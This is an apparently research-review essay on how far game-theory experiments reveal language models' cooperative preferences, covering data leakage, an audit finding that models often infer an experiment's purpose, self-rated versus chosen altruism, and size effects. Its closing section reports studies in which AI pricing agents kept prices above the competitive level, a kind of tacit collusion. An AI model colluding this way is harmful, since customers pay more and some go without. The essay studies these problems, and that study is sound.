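Language models are trained on textbooks and research papers about the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices in these games may reproduce that material instead of revealing a preference. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to an experiment on social conventions by Flint Ashery and colleagues. In that experiment, pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list. Both earned 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over time, the whole population settled on one name.

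Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified the set-up as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that we can't tell whether the agents developed a convention or reproduced published findings.

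A model may recognise a game when asked but not use that knowledge while playing. It can also work out from the payoffs that it should repeat a successful choice, without having read about similar experiments. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that contamination is an important concern but argue that researchers can still study how populations of models organise themselves. Every name in their game earns the same reward, so an agent that knows the theory still can't tell which one will win.

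That defence is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer for a single round is to defect. But the published literature also describes many people cooperating, so a model that copied it might cooperate or defect.

Researchers can test for recitation by giving the options neutral names, which removes the most obvious cues, and by changing the payoffs, which prevents a model from repeating an answer tied to familiar numbers. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that these disguises are enough, because a model may still recognise the structure of the game. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would then need to know how people play it before claiming that models behave similarly.

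Reversing the norm is a more direct test, because the evidence in the prompt then contradicts the famous result. In Chen's experiment, the agents followed the evidence.

The payoff-scaling results also count against simple recitation. A model that only repeated the textbook answer should give the same answer whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. But it might recognise the game less easily when the numbers look unusual, so the results don't rule out recitation.

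### Missing controls in groups of agents

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six requirements for experiments that use groups of language models to study human social behaviour. In the September 2026 version, the researchers checked 576 studies from 350 papers. The table shows how often studies of strategic games and social dilemmas met each requirement, excluding studies that gave too little information to judge.

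| Principle | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds or characters | 80% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not only to summary figures | 92% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 87% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the result | 46% |
| Unawareness | Models can't identify the purpose of the experiment | 17% |
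| Realism | Researchers compare results with real human data and not only with theory | 32% |

Of the 576 studies, 91 per cent broke at least one principle and 14 met all six. To test unawareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the study's purpose. A study failed this test if at least half of the models inferred its purpose correctly. Every ultimatum and dictator game study that the researchers could assess failed.

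These failures can change a result. In one fake news experiment, the original prompt instructed agents to show confirmation bias. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

In another experiment, agents adjusted their friendships after reading who was friends with whom. When they instead had to infer these friendships from conversation, the share of relationships that fitted a well-known theory of social balance fell from 61 to 34 per cent. The researchers attribute much of this drop to the models no longer recognising the theory, but the agents also had less direct information.

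The researchers repeated five experiments, none of them a cooperation game. One, on the growth of social networks, produced a similar pattern after the redesign. The audit therefore shows that poor controls are common, but not how many findings about cooperation would change with better controls.

Some of the ratings also depend on which model made them. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28 per cent of studies as meeting the requirement for minimal control, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73 per cent as meeting it. Average agreement between the models and human reviewers on this question was only moderate.

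Some principles do not apply to research about the models themselves. Identical agents are a poor substitute for a human population, but they are a reasonable way to study a company that runs many copies of one model. Human data are unnecessary if the researcher makes no claim about people. Leading instructions are a problem whether the research is about people or models, because they can produce the behaviour the experiment is supposed to detect.

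### Imaginary points and stated altruism

Models lose nothing when they give away points in a game, but they still respond to imaginary losses. Chen found that label effects shrank once agents could keep points for themselves. An agent that negotiates for a company spends the company's money, so a model that splits its own imaginary points evenly may not split the company's budget evenly.

Asking models how altruistic they are doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared what 24 models said about themselves with what they chose. The models rated their agreement with 15 statements about altruism on a scale from 1 to 7. They then chose between two options in each of 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend should keep $100 or donate all of it.

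On average, the models rated their own altruism at the equivalent of 77.5 per cent but chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89 per cent and choosing altruistically in 56 per cent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose altruistically slightly more often than its self-rating implied, and Llama 3.1 8B exceeded its self-rating by 17 percentage points.

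The size of the average gap means little, because one percentage measures how strongly a model agrees with statements about helping others and the other measures how often it recommends giving away $100. Fairly strong agreement doesn't imply any particular rate of giving. An earlier version of the test included a balanced third option, and every model chose it every time.

The scenarios also don't measure sacrifice well. The prompts asked the models to advise a friend, so the models gave up nothing. In one scenario, the altruistic answer was to swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help. A model could advise against that without being selfish, because the swim is dangerous for an untrained rescuer.

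The correlation between the models' self-ratings and choices is more informative because it doesn't depend on the two scales matching. It was 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Self-ratings may therefore contain some information about behaviour, but 24 models are too few to be sure.

### Could these problems look like an effect of size?

Larger models may recognise famous games more often than smaller ones, which could make them cooperate at different rates even if their preferences are the same. Suppose two models both cooperate 60 per cent of the time in an unfamiliar game and 20 per cent when they recognise a prisoner's dilemma. If the smaller model recognises a quarter of the prompts, it will cooperate 50 per cent of the time overall. If the larger one recognises three quarters, it will cooperate 30 per cent of the time. A researcher could mistake this gap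 for a difference in selfishness.

The evidence for this is only indirect. In the PIMMUR research, older models such as GPT-4o identified the purpose of an experiment in 51 per cent of cases, while newer ones did so in 65 per cent. The researchers conclude that the problem grows with capability. But the older models were tested on a pilot set of 39 papers and the newer ones on the full set, so some of the increase may come from the studies themselves. The comparison is also between model generations, not parameter counts.

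Training can cause a similar problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that comparisons between models are misleading when some have had more training relevant to a test. They studied tests of capability, but the same problem could affect games. A newer model may have been trained on more papers about language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, including the prompts used.

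A model that follows instructions more closely may also appear to have different preferences, and the direction of this bias depends on the prompt. If a prompt tells players to maximise their own points, a larger model might defect more because it follows that instruction better. If the prompt gives it a cooperative persona, it could cooperate more for the same reason.

Larger models aren't necessarily more stable either. GPT-5.2, a full-size model, was almost as sensitive to persona format as Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest tier. To test whether size affects preferences, researchers could give models from one family the same set of familiar and invented games, in several wordings and without a stated goal. They could check separately whether each model understands the payoffs and recognises the game. If larger and smaller models still behaved differently across these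 versions, that would be much better evidence that their preferences differ.

### Do game results predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) provides the best evidence that games can predict performance on other tasks. The researchers tested 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six games. They then had the same models work in teams, where agents with specialised roles shared a budget, analysed a scientific dataset and wrote a report. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could check the reports against known answers.

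Results in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for several other factors. Models that chose higher effort in a coordination game produced more accurate reports. The games also took far less time to run than the scientific tasks, so they could be a quick way to screen models for teamwork.

But that coordination game doesn't measure willingness to sacrifice. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10 points. A player who chose 9 instead would earn only 9, so even a selfish player should choose 10 if they expect everyone else to. High effort may therefore show confidence in the other players, or a good understanding of the rules, more than concern for others.

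The scientific task is similarly limited. Its agents had a common goal, so it is a reasonable test of teamwork but provides little evidence of how a model would treat a rival or a stranger. Leng and Yuan found that choices in the dictator game poorly predicted how models treated colleagues and customers. A game probably predicts behaviour better when its incentives resemble those of the real task.

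Kumar and colleagues also found that larger models played closer to the group's best outcome. On a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, a tenfold increase in parameters moved a model about 0.05 or 0.06 towards 0 (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). This effect is small compared with the differences between games, and somewhat smaller than typical differences between model families.

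The analysis controlled for model family and for scores on a mathematics test, so it is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of large and small models. It did not control for how often each model recognised the games. The six games include the coordination game, so part of the size effect may reflect better coordination rather than a greater willingness to give something up. On average, models trained to reason at length were no further from the group's best outcome than other models.

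### When cooperation harms outsiders

Even a reliable disposition to cooperate would not always be good for other people. Suppose two sellers can each make a product for $4 and charge either $8 or $10. At $8 they have 100 customers between them, and at $10 they have 90. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices are the same. These are the profits:

| | Other seller charges $10 | Other seller charges $8 |
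|---|---|---|
| **You charge $10** | $270 each | $0 for you, $400 for the other |
| **You charge $8** | $400 for you, $0 for the other | $200 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means keeping the price at $10. Whatever the other seller does, you earn more by charging $8, but both of you earn more if neither cuts the price than if both do. In repeated play, the threat of a price war can keep prices high, just as the threat of retaliation can sustain other kinds of cooperation.

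Cooperation raises the sellers' combined profit from $400 to $540. But the 90 remaining customers pay $180 more in total and another ten go without the product, so the customers lose more than the sellers gain. A researcher who counted only the sellers' payoffs would record full cooperation and higher social welfare, because the customers aren't players in the game.

There is already some evidence of this behaviour in language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of strategic experiments on language models, lists a 2024 study in which models reached prices and profits above the competitive level. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites research by Fish and colleagues as a reason to worry that pricing agents could learn to collude without an explicit agreement.

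A model that always helps its partner could be a poor choice for setting prices, because it might cooperate with another seller to keep prices high at customers' expense. Researchers could test whether customers' losses affect the model's prices by running the same pricing game with and without information about those losses. If the model kept prices high in both versions, its cooperation would extend only to the other seller.
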